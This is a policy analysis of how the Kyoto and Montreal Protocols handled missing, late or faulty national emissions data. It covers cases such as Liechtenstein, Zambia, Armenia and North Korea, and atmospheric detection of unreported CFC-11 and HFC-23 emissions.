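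In June, the branch invited the log's administrator to let Liechtenstein retire the units "on an exceptional basis". Liechtenstein retired them on 9 September 2025, exactly two years after the deadline. The branch closed the case by consensus on 22 September, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025).

### A deduction of two million tonnes from nothing

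The final decision gives the formula for the deduction but not the result. Liechtenstein had retired no units, so all of its emissions counted as excess:

1.3 × (1,558,777 − 0) = 2,026,410 tonnes

That is more than ten years' worth of Liechtenstein's allowance. In a third commitment period with the same length and target, the deduction would have cancelled the country's whole assigned amount and left it about 470,000 tonnes short at the start.

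No third period followed, so the branch had nothing to deduct the tonnes from. Liechtenstein's late retirement brought the excess down to zero, which would have been a sensible reason to cancel the deduction, but the branch closed the case without mentioning the deduction or saying whether it had cancelled it.

No other country in the table of cases came before the branch for exceeding its emissions limit. Canada, which might have exceeded its limit, left the treaty before the first period ended. Liechtenstein therefore appears to be the only country the branch ever found in breach of its Kyoto emissions commitment, even though it had more than enough units to comply.

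### Whether a clerical lapse deserved the same finding

It made sense to insist on retirement because a country can still sell a unit or use it for something else until the unit is retired. Holding enough units is therefore not the same as using them to meet the target. A fixed deadline also treats every country alike and spares the branch from investigating excuses. In this case, the branch had to rely on Liechtenstein's own account of what had gone wrong in its offices.

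These reasons matter less after the deadline. Trading between countries ended on the same day, so Liechtenstein could no longer sell its units. Reviewers could also see from the official records that it had enough of them. The branch could therefore distinguish a country that had failed to retire its units from one that had too few, without judging anyone's motives.

The formula for the deduction made the lack of such a distinction worse. If another country had the same assigned amount, exceeded it by 10 per cent and retired all its units, its excess would be 155,604 tonnes and its deduction 202,286 tonnes. Liechtenstein, unlike that country, had no shortage of units, but its deduction was ten times as large.

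A separate finding of failure to retire units on time would have been more accurate. The branch could have combined it with a short period for late retirement and kept the 1.3 multiplier for any units still not retired when it ended. Countries might then treat the later date as the real deadline, but a modest charge for lateness, unrelated to the country's total emissions, would discourage that.

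An automatic warning before the deadline would have been simpler still. Liechtenstein's new staff believed the retirement had already taken place, and a message showing a zero balance in the retirement account would probably have corrected that belief. The branch's decisions do not mention any such warning.

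## How the Montreal Protocol handles missing and faulty data

When a country's Article 7 data are late or appear to show a breach, the Ozone Secretariat writes to the government to ask for an explanation. The government can send the missing figures, correct a mistake or explain what happened, and many cases end there. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) names 16 countries whose reported figures had exceeded a limit. By July 2026, corrected data had cleared six and revised baselines two more. If the new figures are right, half of the apparent breaches were due to errors in the data.

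### The procedure step by step

Article 8 of the Protocol left the details of a non-compliance procedure for later. According to Victor's *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), the United States proposed a detailed procedure near the end of the negotiations, but some European delegates thought this was a tactic to clutter the agenda. Governments adopted an interim version in 1990 and a final one, decision IV/5, in 1992. In 1998, decision X/10 also required the Implementation Committee to identify the facts and possible causes of each case.

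The committee normally meets twice a year, and its members represent their governments, unlike the members of Kyoto's enforcement branch. Its job is to seek "an amicable solution", according to the 1992 text in UNEP's *Annex IV*. The Meeting of the Parties may consider the circumstances of a case when it decides on the committee's recommendations.

A case can start in three ways:

- Another party can complain in writing, with supporting information. The Secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the country concerned normally has three months to reply.
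- The Secretariat can ask a country about a possible breach that it notices while preparing its reports. If the country doesn't answer within three months, or the matter remains unresolved, the Secretariat informs the committee.
- A country can report itself if it can't comply despite its best efforts.

Victor's study, which runs to the end of 1995, records no formal complaint by one government against another. The first formal cases came in 1995, when Russia and four other formerly communist countries said they were about to exceed their limits. Israel reported itself in 2025 for consuming 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60. It exceeded the limit because a wartime emergency order had lifted its import limits for defence and medical uses. It consumed 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

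When some countries warned the Secretariat that they might break a limit in future, the committee put off discussing their cases until a breach occurred. The Secretariat criticised this practice in an analysis of the committee's work from 2015 to 2024, and thought that earlier help would encourage countries to be more open about their difficulties. The analysis appears in UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), which covers the July 2025 meeting.

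Most data problems reach the committee through the Secretariat, as Zambia's did. On 30 May 2025, Zambia reported HFC consumption for 2024 equivalent to 1,166,837 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 699,513. The Secretariat asked about the excess on 25 July. Zambia replied on 8 October that it had made a typing error and would send an official correction, but it missed the three-month deadline. On 31 October, the first day of the committee's autumn meeting, it submitted new data that were still over the limit, at 857,857 tonnes. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) covers that meeting and contains the draft decision that the committee then sent to the Meeting of the Parties.

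The Meeting declared Zambia in non-compliance and gave it until 31 March 2026 to explain. Zambia replied a week before the deadline that its officials had counted some refrigerants twice, once as mixtures and once as the separate ingredients. The corrected figures, which the officials had checked against the records of the revenue authority and the statistics agency, put the country within its limit. The committee closed the case in July 2026. Zambia's first figures for 2025 had also been too high, and it had corrected them.

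Zambia's case took almost 14 months, whereas Kyoto's expedited procedure allowed about 15 weeks. But Zambia could still trade and receive international assistance while the case was open, so the delay did it little harm.

The 1992 text does not presume that a country that fails to explain itself has broken a limit. In practice, the committee relies on the country's own figures once the time for a reply has passed. In November 2025 it acted on Tajikistan's excess consumption for 2023 but not on a similar excess for 2024, because the three months Tajikistan had to reply about the 2024 figure had not ended. If a country sends no data, the committee can find that it has failed to report, but it does not fill the gap with an estimate, which Kyoto's reviewers would have done.

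### What the Secretariat can check

The Secretariat can compare what exporting and importing countries report. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the controlled substances they exported in 2024, while importers named the source for only 72 per cent of imports. In May 2026, the Secretariat sent the export figures to the 161 destination countries so they could look for differences. A difference can come from smuggling, a missing entry, or just a shipment that left in December and arrived in January.

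Developing countries also report their use of controlled substances to the Multilateral Fund, which gives officials a second set of figures. Fund staff have found errors in Article 7 data by comparing the two. However, about 25 countries a year have sent the Fund's forms to the Ozone Secretariat instead of the Article 7 forms, which leaves some required data missing. If the two sets disagree and the country can't settle which is better, decision VII/20 requires the Secretariat to use the Article 7 figures.

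The Secretariat therefore can't override a government's number. The committee may gather information in a country only at that country's request, and a Secretariat official told members in 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. All these checks compare one set of paperwork with another, so they are of little use for detecting unreported production, such as that of the CFC-11 scientists later found in the air.

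### Countries that report late

Every year, some countries miss the 30 September reporting deadline. Usually a few weeks later, the Meeting of the Parties adopts a decision that names the countries whose data are still missing and declares them in non-compliance. The figures below are from UNEP, with those for 2024 from its later report. There were 197 parties until 2018 and 198 from 2019.

| Year of the data | Parties that missed the deadline | Parties still missing when named |
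|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 | 2 |
| 2016 | 17 | 0 |
| 2017 | 7 | 2 |
| 2018 | 27 | 0 |
| 2019 | 22 | 2 |
| 2020 | 18 | 1 |
| 2021 | 22 | 4 |
| 2022 | 23 | 3 |
| 2023 | 35 | 6 |
| 2024 | 28 | 4 |

Over the ten years, about nine in ten late reports arrived before the Meeting adopted its list of countries that had not reported. Some would have arrived by then anyway, but the pattern suggests that many governments treat the date of adoption as the real deadline. Until 2025, a country could stay off the list by reporting before its adoption, even during the Meeting. For the 2024 data, the committee set a cut-off of 31 October.

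The four countries that missed this cut-off were Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe. All but Armenia had reported by July 2026, and their data showed they were within their limits. The committee urged Armenia to report, preferably by 15 September. Iceland had also been on the previous year's list, so late reporting is not limited to poor countries.

Late reports delay the review of possible breaches. When many reports arrive in October, the Secretariat can't process them all before the committee's autumn meeting, so the committee can't review a possible breach until the following summer. According to the Secretariat's analysis, up to two years can pass between a possible breach and the committee's review.

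By 17 July 2026, more than two months before the deadline, 113 parties had reported for 2025. Six other parties had recently ratified the Kigali Amendment and owed HFC data for one or more of their baseline years: Azerbaijan, the Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saudi Arabia. Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia were members of the committee, so their representatives left the meeting during the discussion.

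### The reporting failures of the early 1990s

Reporting was much worse when the procedure was new. In 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others had overdue baseline data, according to Victor. A third of the parties had not sent their annual data for 1992, and by 1995 about half had not sent their data for 1993.

The committee invited the worst offenders to explain themselves. It invited nine countries to a meeting in 1993, and six came. Five of the six brought their data or had submitted them shortly before. The Maldives, Togo, and Trinidad and Tobago did not attend. In 1994 it invited seven countries, and five came. Three had just reported, and the other two gave a timetable for reporting. Lebanon and Swaziland did not attend.

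Victor thinks the invitations probably sped up reporting by giving governments a deadline. But he thinks money from the Multilateral Fund had a much greater effect in developing countries. The Fund paid for projects to collect the baseline data, often with consultants' help, and for training officials to produce the annual figures. By 1995, every developing country with a long-standing programme of this kind had reported its baseline.

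It is hard to separate the effect of the committee's invitations from that of outside help. Some of the countries that the committee questioned were already collecting data with such help and might have reported at about the same time without an invitation. The committee could do least about late annual data, which was far too common to handle by inviting governments one at a time.

In 1994, the Meeting of the Parties decided that a developing country would lose its funding if it did not report its baseline data within a year of the approval of its national programme and its projects for strengthening institutions. The committee soon recommended withdrawing Mauritania's Article 5 status, and with it access to the Fund. Mauritania submitted its data within days. This is the clearest early example of a threat working, although it is only one case and Mauritania had to produce only one set of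 baseline figures.

Nobody checked the data closely in those years. The Secretariat queried figures that looked unreasonable, but neither it nor any government formally challenged a country's numbers. In 1995, Kuwait's reported consumption was too high for Article 5 status. Kuwait then said its halon figure contained a typing error, and the correction brought its consumption back below the threshold. The explanation may well have been true, but a country could gain a lot from such a correction.

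### What the Multilateral Fund pays for now

The Fund still pays for much of the work of producing and checking the data. Its grants for "institutional strengthening" support national ozone offices, whose staff typically oversee import licences and compile the yearly figures. It also finances surveys of the refrigeration trade, independent checks of consumption data and a compliance assistance programme run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The compliance programme helps officials with reporting and brings them together in regional networks.

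In 2025, the Fund introduced an online system for its own reports. Users can see how their figures have changed from year to year, and the Fund's staff say they have found fewer errors since the system was introduced. Mixtures of HFCs remain difficult because countries may report them as mixtures, as their ingredients or as a combination of the two. Zambia's double counting was a mistake of this kind.

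A national ozone office depends on information from other parts of the government. In Somalia, an intelligence agency monitors and records imported chemicals and certain gases, and the environment ministry has struggled to get the records. The committee can treat commercial and other data as confidential, but the country has to obtain the data first.

Funding also gives countries an incentive to exaggerate their baselines. The Fund's executive committee uses official baselines when it approves projects and assesses how much money they need. A higher baseline can therefore help a country get a larger grant as well as a looser limit.

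### Estimates, zeros and corrections

Many governments have used best estimates for their baseline years. Victor thought some may not have known they could do this until the committee and the Secretariat pointed it out. An estimate gets a country into the system quickly, but many of today's requests to revise baselines come from countries whose first figures proved incomplete.

Blank cells have a simpler remedy. Since decision XXIV/14 in 2012, countries have had to enter zeros instead of leaving cells blank. More than 70 parties left blanks that year, compared with 15 in their data for 2023. The online form helps because it asks users to confirm that blanks mean zero, but many countries don't use it. Over ten years, every country that left blanks later confirmed that they meant zero. A blank does not lead to a declaration of non-compliance, although some countries take months to confirm what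 theirs mean.

A country can correct an ordinary year's data without approval by sending the new figure with an explanatory note, under decision VI/5. It needs the approval of the Meeting of the Parties to correct a baseline year, because the correction also changes its limit.

For a time, countries could get around this rule by labelling their figures "provisional", which a checkbox on the online form made easy. In 2025, the Secretariat's list included 18 parties with provisional data. The committee could not determine whether these parties were in compliance, and a country might have been able to replace a provisional baseline without presenting evidence. In July 2025, the committee agreed that the Secretariat would treat all data as final, since the procedures for correcting them were sufficient.

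A figure can also be correct but misleading. If a factory makes a chemical in December for use as feedstock abroad the next year, the country's production may exceed its limit in the first year even though the use is allowed. Decisions XVIII/17 and XXII/20 let countries explain such stockpiling. For 2024, the European Union, France and Spain reported unintended production awaiting destruction, and Israel reported methyl bromide for later export as feedstock. The Secretariat listed these cases separately from possible breaches.

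The parties also made an exception for countries where the pandemic distorted consumption during their HFC baseline years. Under this exception (decision XXXV/16), the committee has postponed its review of Saint Lucia's compliance.

### Raising or lowering a baseline

Under Decision XV/19, a country that wants to change its baseline must say which years' data are wrong, explain why, and describe how it collected and checked the new data. It must also send evidence such as import licences, invoices, customs and shipping documents, or survey reports.

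Morocco asked for and got an increase of 889,244 tonnes, or 42 per cent, in its HFC baseline. Its customs codes had grouped mixtures together, so officials could not tell which substances had come in, and its figures for 2022 left out mixtures. Morocco sent import and export invoices that matched its new figures. The committee postponed the request in July 2025 because the latest data had arrived just before the meeting, then recommended approval in November. The new baseline put Morocco within its limit.

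Armenia wanted an increase of 56 per cent, based on a survey of its HFC use, but the committee found the evidence insufficient at four meetings in a row. Armenia belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia, and does not monitor trade with the other members. One of its representatives estimated that 90 per cent of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces based in Russia. One marketplace could account for only 7 tonnes over about five years, and the other supplied no figures. Armenia also had invoices from one importer for about 33 tonnes in 2020.

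Members sympathised with Armenia but worried about setting a precedent for other countries in customs unions. One member pointed out that a survey of gas in equipment and stocks can give a very different result from the treaty's formula, which is based on imports and production. The committee suggested an independent check, paid for by the Multilateral Fund, and Armenia agreed. The results are due in 2027, and Armenia's old baseline stands until then.

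The committee has been more willing to accept other kinds of document than to accept none. After a fire at Guinea's customs office destroyed some of its records, the committee accepted reports from importers, which matched the amounts Guinea had claimed. Mali says insecurity since 2012 has made invoices and customs records unavailable. It has so far sent only signed declarations from importers, and in July 2026 the committee asked for further evidence.

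When the committee does not approve a request, it is usually asking for more evidence. Between 2015 and 2024, it approved only two of the 12 requests to change HFC baselines. In July 2025, however, it recommended approval for seven countries it had previously turned down, after they sent more documents.

These revisions can more than double the reported figure. Nigeria's average for 2020 to 2022 rose from 9.5 million tonnes to 19.3 million, while Niue's figure for 2021 rose from 74 tonnes to 179. Of the 11 countries whose revisions the committee recommended in 2025, nine asked only for increases. This might be because weak customs systems tend to miss imports, and perhaps also because a government that has overstated its baseline has little reason to look for the mistake.

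Brazil and Belize both corrected figures that had favoured them. Brazil lowered its HFC figure for 2022 by 12 per cent after some trade licences had expired or been cancelled. In Belize, staff had converted units incorrectly, and the correction would cut the country's baseline by 67 per cent. The committee recommended Belize's correction in July 2026, after the Secretariat's own check produced the same figures.

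Guinea raised its HFC figures but also cut its older HCFC figures by more than 95 per cent, as it had agreed to do in a funding proposal to the Multilateral Fund. Both changes affected its HFC limit, because a developing country's baseline is its average HFC consumption plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. The HFC correction alone would have raised Guinea's baseline by about 437,000 tonnes, but the HCFC correction lowered it by about 465,000. Anyone looking only at the HFC request would have thought Guinea stood to gain a higher limit, when its total baseline fell slightly, from 1.83 million tonnes to 1.80 million.

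### Plans of action and cautions

If a country really has exceeded its limit, the Meeting of the Parties can choose from three kinds of measure on an "indicative list" it adopted in 1992. Item A is assistance, including help with collecting and reporting data. Item B is a caution. Item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as the right to trade in a controlled substance.

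The usual response combines help with a plan of action, in which the country promises yearly limits and new policies. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against a limit of 25,280. It blamed a volcanic eruption, the rebuilding that followed and growing demand for cooling. Its first plan would not have brought it back into compliance until 2034 or 2035, which the committee thought was far too slow.

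In June 2026, the country submitted a new plan, prepared with UNEP. It had cut its consumption to 17,599 tonnes in 2025, but the import restrictions had made it hard to service existing equipment. The plan therefore allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, well above the treaty limit, and schedules a return to compliance for 2027. The committee recommended that the Meeting accept the plan. By then, the Multilateral Fund had approved $2.1 million to help the country comply with the Protocol.

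A country that follows its plan continues to receive assistance and counts as a party "in good standing". The decision normally also warns that the parties will consider item C if the country doesn't return to compliance. The committee's drafts on Saint Vincent, Tajikistan and Zambia in 2025 contained this warning, as did its draft on Israel in 2026, but the one on Mali did not. Since small and cooperative countries receive the warning as well as difficult ones, it probably frightens few of them.

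The committee has little leverage over a government that doesn't reply. Cabo Verde reported HFC consumption of 108,546 tonnes for 2024, almost three times its limit, and did not answer a letter in April 2026 or a reminder in June. The committee gave it until September. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 on its system for licensing HFC imports and exports. It has ignored repeated messages, even though the official who receives them sends in the country's data every year.

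### North Korea and the first suspension

The Meeting of the Parties used item C for the first time in November 2025, 33 years after it adopted the list. It suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties.

North Korea had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019. In 2020 it submitted a plan of action to return to compliance by 2023, but said that this would depend on technical and financial assistance from the Multilateral Fund. It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022. These are its figures for the other years, in weighted tonnes:

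| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

North Korea's excess in 2021 was tiny. In March 2024, two of its representatives told the Secretariat that it was a calculation error. North Korea could have corrected it with an explanatory note, but never sent one. The committee repeatedly asked for an explanation at its meetings, and the Meeting of the Parties issued cautions in 2020, 2023 and 2024.

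The later excesses were more serious. A North Korean representative told the committee at its July 2025 meeting that a lack of assistance had caused them. UN Security Council sanctions had made it essentially impossible for UN agencies to run projects in the country. Several members accepted that this was beyond the committee's control, but they asked for a revised plan by 15 September and warned that they would otherwise recommend stronger measures. North Korea did not reply, and the committee recommended the suspension in November.

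The suspension probably had little effect on supplies, because no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, though a few reported small imports from North Korea in 2025. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable but said it would continue to carry out its obligations.

The evidence against North Korea came from its own reports. It could have avoided the questions about 2021 by reporting 0.01 tonnes less production and 0.03 tonnes less consumption, and nobody would have noticed. This shows a weakness in punishing a country on the basis of data it supplies itself. Reporting the higher amounts does not prove that North Korea's other figures are accurate.

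The suspension will last until North Korea's data show that it is back in compliance, unless the Meeting decides otherwise. North Korea says it can't comply without assistance, which the sanctions prevent. In July 2026, the committee asked the Secretariat to summarise what the sanctions allow, look into an online workshop for North Korean officials and, if they still didn't reply, seek another country's help in reaching them.

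## When measurements of the air contradicted the reported figures

Scientists can check Article 7 data against air samples, which do not depend on any government's records. The Montreal Protocol had phased out worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. However, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen after 2012.

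### How air samples give an emission estimate

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its partners fill pairs of flasks with air about once a week at 12 remote sites, when the wind brings clean air. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, measures how much CFC-11 each flask contains. The measurements from a pair typically agree to within about 0.1 per cent.

The sites are far from any factory and the gas lasts for decades, so their average shows how much CFC-11 the whole atmosphere holds. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Researchers can therefore calculate emissions from the amount in the air and how fast it changes:

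emissions = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.75 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 57.5 years. About 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. A fall of 33,000 tonnes would mean emissions of 67,000.

The example uses round numbers for the amount in the air, but its results match the real ones. Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13 per cent. Ranges like these usually cover one standard deviation, so the true value should fall inside them about two-thirds of the time.

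The difference in concentration between the hemispheres was a second clue. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a rise in northern emissions widens the difference. It widened by 50 per cent after 2012.

The lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, but this has little effect on the result. With a lifetime of 52 years instead of 57.5, the estimated increase in emissions is 21 ± 11 per cent. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere are a bigger problem because they can also slow the fall in concentrations near the ground. The researchers simulated this with detailed climate models and concluded that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. But circulation could not explain all of the observed change, because in simulations that kept emissions constant after 2012, concentrations fell faster than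 measured and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow.

The extra gas could also have come from old products. In 2008, foam and equipment still held about 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaks out slowly. The share leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years to explain the measurements. Demolishing old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. The researchers therefore thought that someone was making new CFC-11 that nobody had reported to the Ozone Secretariat.

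### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Air samples from Mauna Loa, a mountain observatory in Hawaii, provided the first evidence of where the gas came from. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Weather records showed that the air in these samples had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia. This evidence suggested a source in that region but did not identify the country.

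A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol narrowed down the source of the emissions in 2019, using stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to the mainland to detect separate plumes of pollution. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that spikes in CFC-11 there grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling regional emissions. The team then used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, as its members explained in Dialogue Earth, and worked out which emissions would produce the measured spikes.

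The study found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but too few stations were in the right places to tell. The Conversation (2019) noted that the study exposed shortcomings in the networks for detecting regional emissions.

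The studies measured emissions, whereas the treaty limits production and consumption. Foam keeps much of its CFC-11 for decades, so the illegal factories had probably made more than the extra amount in the air. The studies were strong evidence of unreported production, but they were not enough to calculate a figure that could replace China's.

### What the parties and China did

In November 2018, the Meeting of the Parties asked its scientific and technical panels to investigate the emissions and their possible sources. It also asked all parties to enforce the ban and pass on relevant information. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production facilities, according to The Conversation.

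China does not appear to have been formally found in non-compliance, and no case about the CFC-11 appears to have come before the Implementation Committee. The Secretariat finds most possible breaches by comparing reported figures with limits, and China's reported figures were within its limits.

The contrast with North Korea is awkward for the treaty, even though there was good reason to treat the two countries differently, since China acted against the factories while North Korea stopped answering letters. North Korea itself reported that its 2023 HCFC production was about 25 weighted tonnes over its limit. It faced a formal case and eventually lost the right to trade in those chemicals. China faced no formal case, although the extra CFC-11 emissions from the east of the country came to about 7,000 weighted tonnes a year, based on CFC-11's ozone-depleting potential of 1.

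Scientists measured the later fall in emissions the same way they had measured the rise. Using data from Gosan and Hateruma, they estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before 2013. Global concentrations also began falling faster again. The timing suggests that publicity and factory closures worked, although nobody can separate their effects.

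The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2021), a campaign group, pointed out that the exact scale of the unexpected emissions and the amount of CFC-11 left in products were still unknown. The response was also slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but the first study did not appear until 2018, and the study that located the source followed in 2019.

### Whether the government knew

The amount of CFC-11 in the air would be the same whether a government knew about the factories and left their output out of its report or the factories hid their output from the government. More stations or better models could locate a factory more precisely, but they could not show what officials in Beijing knew. ZME Science, a popular-science site, reported in 2018 that the researchers thought production might be going on without the local government's knowledge.

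Local officials might also have protected a factory without telling the national government, or an environment ministry might have had warnings and not followed them up. An official who fills in the Article 7 form honestly can still submit a false figure if nobody inspects the factories.

Only investigation on the ground can show who knew about the production. EIA investigators had exposed widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, which showed who was buying the gas. Investigators could use sales records and purchases of raw materials to trace the gas from those buyers to the factories that made it. Permits, inspection reports and tax files could then show whether officials had dealt with a factory and what they had seen there. An unregistered workshop that sold its product under a false label would suggest that the owners were hiding from the state, but a government would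 find it much harder to explain illegal production at a large licensed plant that inspectors had visited several times.

The government's reaction is weaker evidence, because a government would probably close the factories once they were exposed, whether or not it had known about them. A refusal to investigate would be stronger evidence.

Whether a government knew about the production should not affect the decision on whether the country broke its limit, because the treaty obliges each party to control production on its territory, whoever owns the factory. But it does affect what to do next. A government that did not know needs better inspections, which other countries may be able to help with. If the government did know, more training for its officials will not make its next report accurate.

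### HFC-23: a gap that remains unexplained

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and a raw material. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable" and report how much they emit.

*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) shows that from 1995 to 2014, the air measurements agreed well with the emissions expected from countries' reports, differing by an average of 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year. After 2014 they diverged. Some developing countries reported destroying or reusing much more of the gas, but global emissions kept rising, peaking at about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019.

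According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which has the latest figures, atmospheric measurements imply HFC-23 emissions of 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024. For 2024, countries reported generating 23,809 tonnes and emitting only 1,003, of which China accounted for 938. The panel estimated that other known sources emit 500 to 2,500 tonnes, bringing the total to between 1,500 and 3,500. This leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained. Under the treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the unexplained emissions equal about 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or nearly all of Croatia's five-year Kyoto limit.

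Regional estimates show where some of it comes from. These are the figures for 2023, in tonnes:

| Area measured | Emissions estimated from the air | Emissions reported under Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 959 |
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 0.04 (all of Japan) |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

The Article 7 figures cover only factories that make HCFCs and HFCs, so other uses of the gas may explain some of the smaller differences. They are unlikely to explain China's difference, which makes up 40 ± 10 per cent of the global gap. North Korea's report is consistent with the measurements, though the estimate is small and uncertain.

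The regional estimates together account for only 43 per cent of global emissions. Since 2019, nobody has been able to use air measurements to estimate HFC-23 emissions from Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, all of which generate the gas. India reported zero emissions from five factories in 2023, and there are no regional measurements to confirm or contradict that.

Factories may be destroying less HFC-23 than they tell their governments, or some sources may be missing from the reports. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looked for other sources large enough to explain the gap and found none. It questioned whether the Article 7 data were complete. It also could not fully explain why average emissions per factory varied so much between countries, or be sure that all countries estimated them the same way. Meters on factory vents and records of when the incinerators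 ran would help settle this by showing how much HFC-23 each plant had destroyed.

Even if a country understated its emissions, it might not have broken the rule on destruction. According to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, any action may depend on what "to the extent practicable" means. David Fahey, a co-chair of the treaty's scientific panel, told the outlet that the science was "pretty clear" and that it was up to governments to decide whether to act.

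So far the parties have asked for more information. How to deal with the discrepancy was one of the more contentious issues at the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat records that the Meeting invited countries to explain their methods voluntarily and to examine their own emissions. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information, though 14 parties reported data. In November 2026, the next Meeting encouraged countries to voluntarily share estimates based on air measurements and asked for more scientific analysis.

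### Why Kyoto's reviewers relied on documents

Kyoto's reviewers checked inventories mainly against documents and statistics. None of the enforcement branch's rulings appears to have relied on measurements of the air. Scientists compared such measurements with the HFC-23 emissions that countries reported under the climate convention, but this was separate from deciding whether a country could trade emissions.

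The likely reasons are practical. CFC-11 and HFC-23 come almost entirely from industry, whereas plants, soils and oceans exchange far more carbon dioxide with the air than people emit, which makes it hard to isolate the emissions from one country's fuel burning. Reviewers also had to correct individual entries, such as methane from landfills, but air measurements over a region usually combine many sources.

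Atmospheric measurements were also imprecise. The estimate of eastern China's extra CFC-11 had an uncertainty of more than 40 per cent, while a Kyoto country could lose its eligibility over an adjustment of just over 7 per cent of its total emissions. Measurements that rough could reveal a large omission but could rarely show whether a country had exceeded the 7 per cent threshold. They might have been useful for a few industrial gases, but these made up a small part of most inventories.

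### Plans for more monitoring stations

At the July 2025 working group meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties, an environmental group warned of looming cuts at NOAA and the US space agency NASA. Several countries cautioned against relying on one country for most of the monitoring, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

That November, the Meeting of the Parties set aside $100,000 for the Secretariat to keep evaluating, in 2026, possible sites for new stations. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* also asked the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to consider paying for pilot projects. Countries discussed possible pilot sites in July 2026, as IISD reported.

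At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. They did not agree to build any, and could not settle matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they had adopted no decision on monitoring, though they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029.

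## Which approach led to better reporting

Because Kyoto and Montreal covered different countries and different data, comparisons within each treaty are more useful than comparisons between them. Both required some reports that affected a country's money or trading rights and others that did not, and governments tended to submit the first kind more punctually. But offices that lacked staff or data often needed help as well as an incentive.

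### Two theories of why countries break treaties

In the 1990s, the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. They thought most breaches came from ambiguous rules, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. Sanctions don't clarify rules or train statisticians, so they recommended publishing each country's performance, questioning governments about shortfalls, settling disputes over the rules' meaning, and providing help. This is known as the managerial view.

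The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with what became known as the enforcement view. They agreed that compliance was generally high and sanctions were rare, but thought this might only show that the commitments were shallow. They considered a treaty deep if it required governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a government can gain by cheating while others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

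High compliance doesn't show which theory is right, because both predict it when a treaty requires little. Their predictions differ when a duty becomes burdensome.

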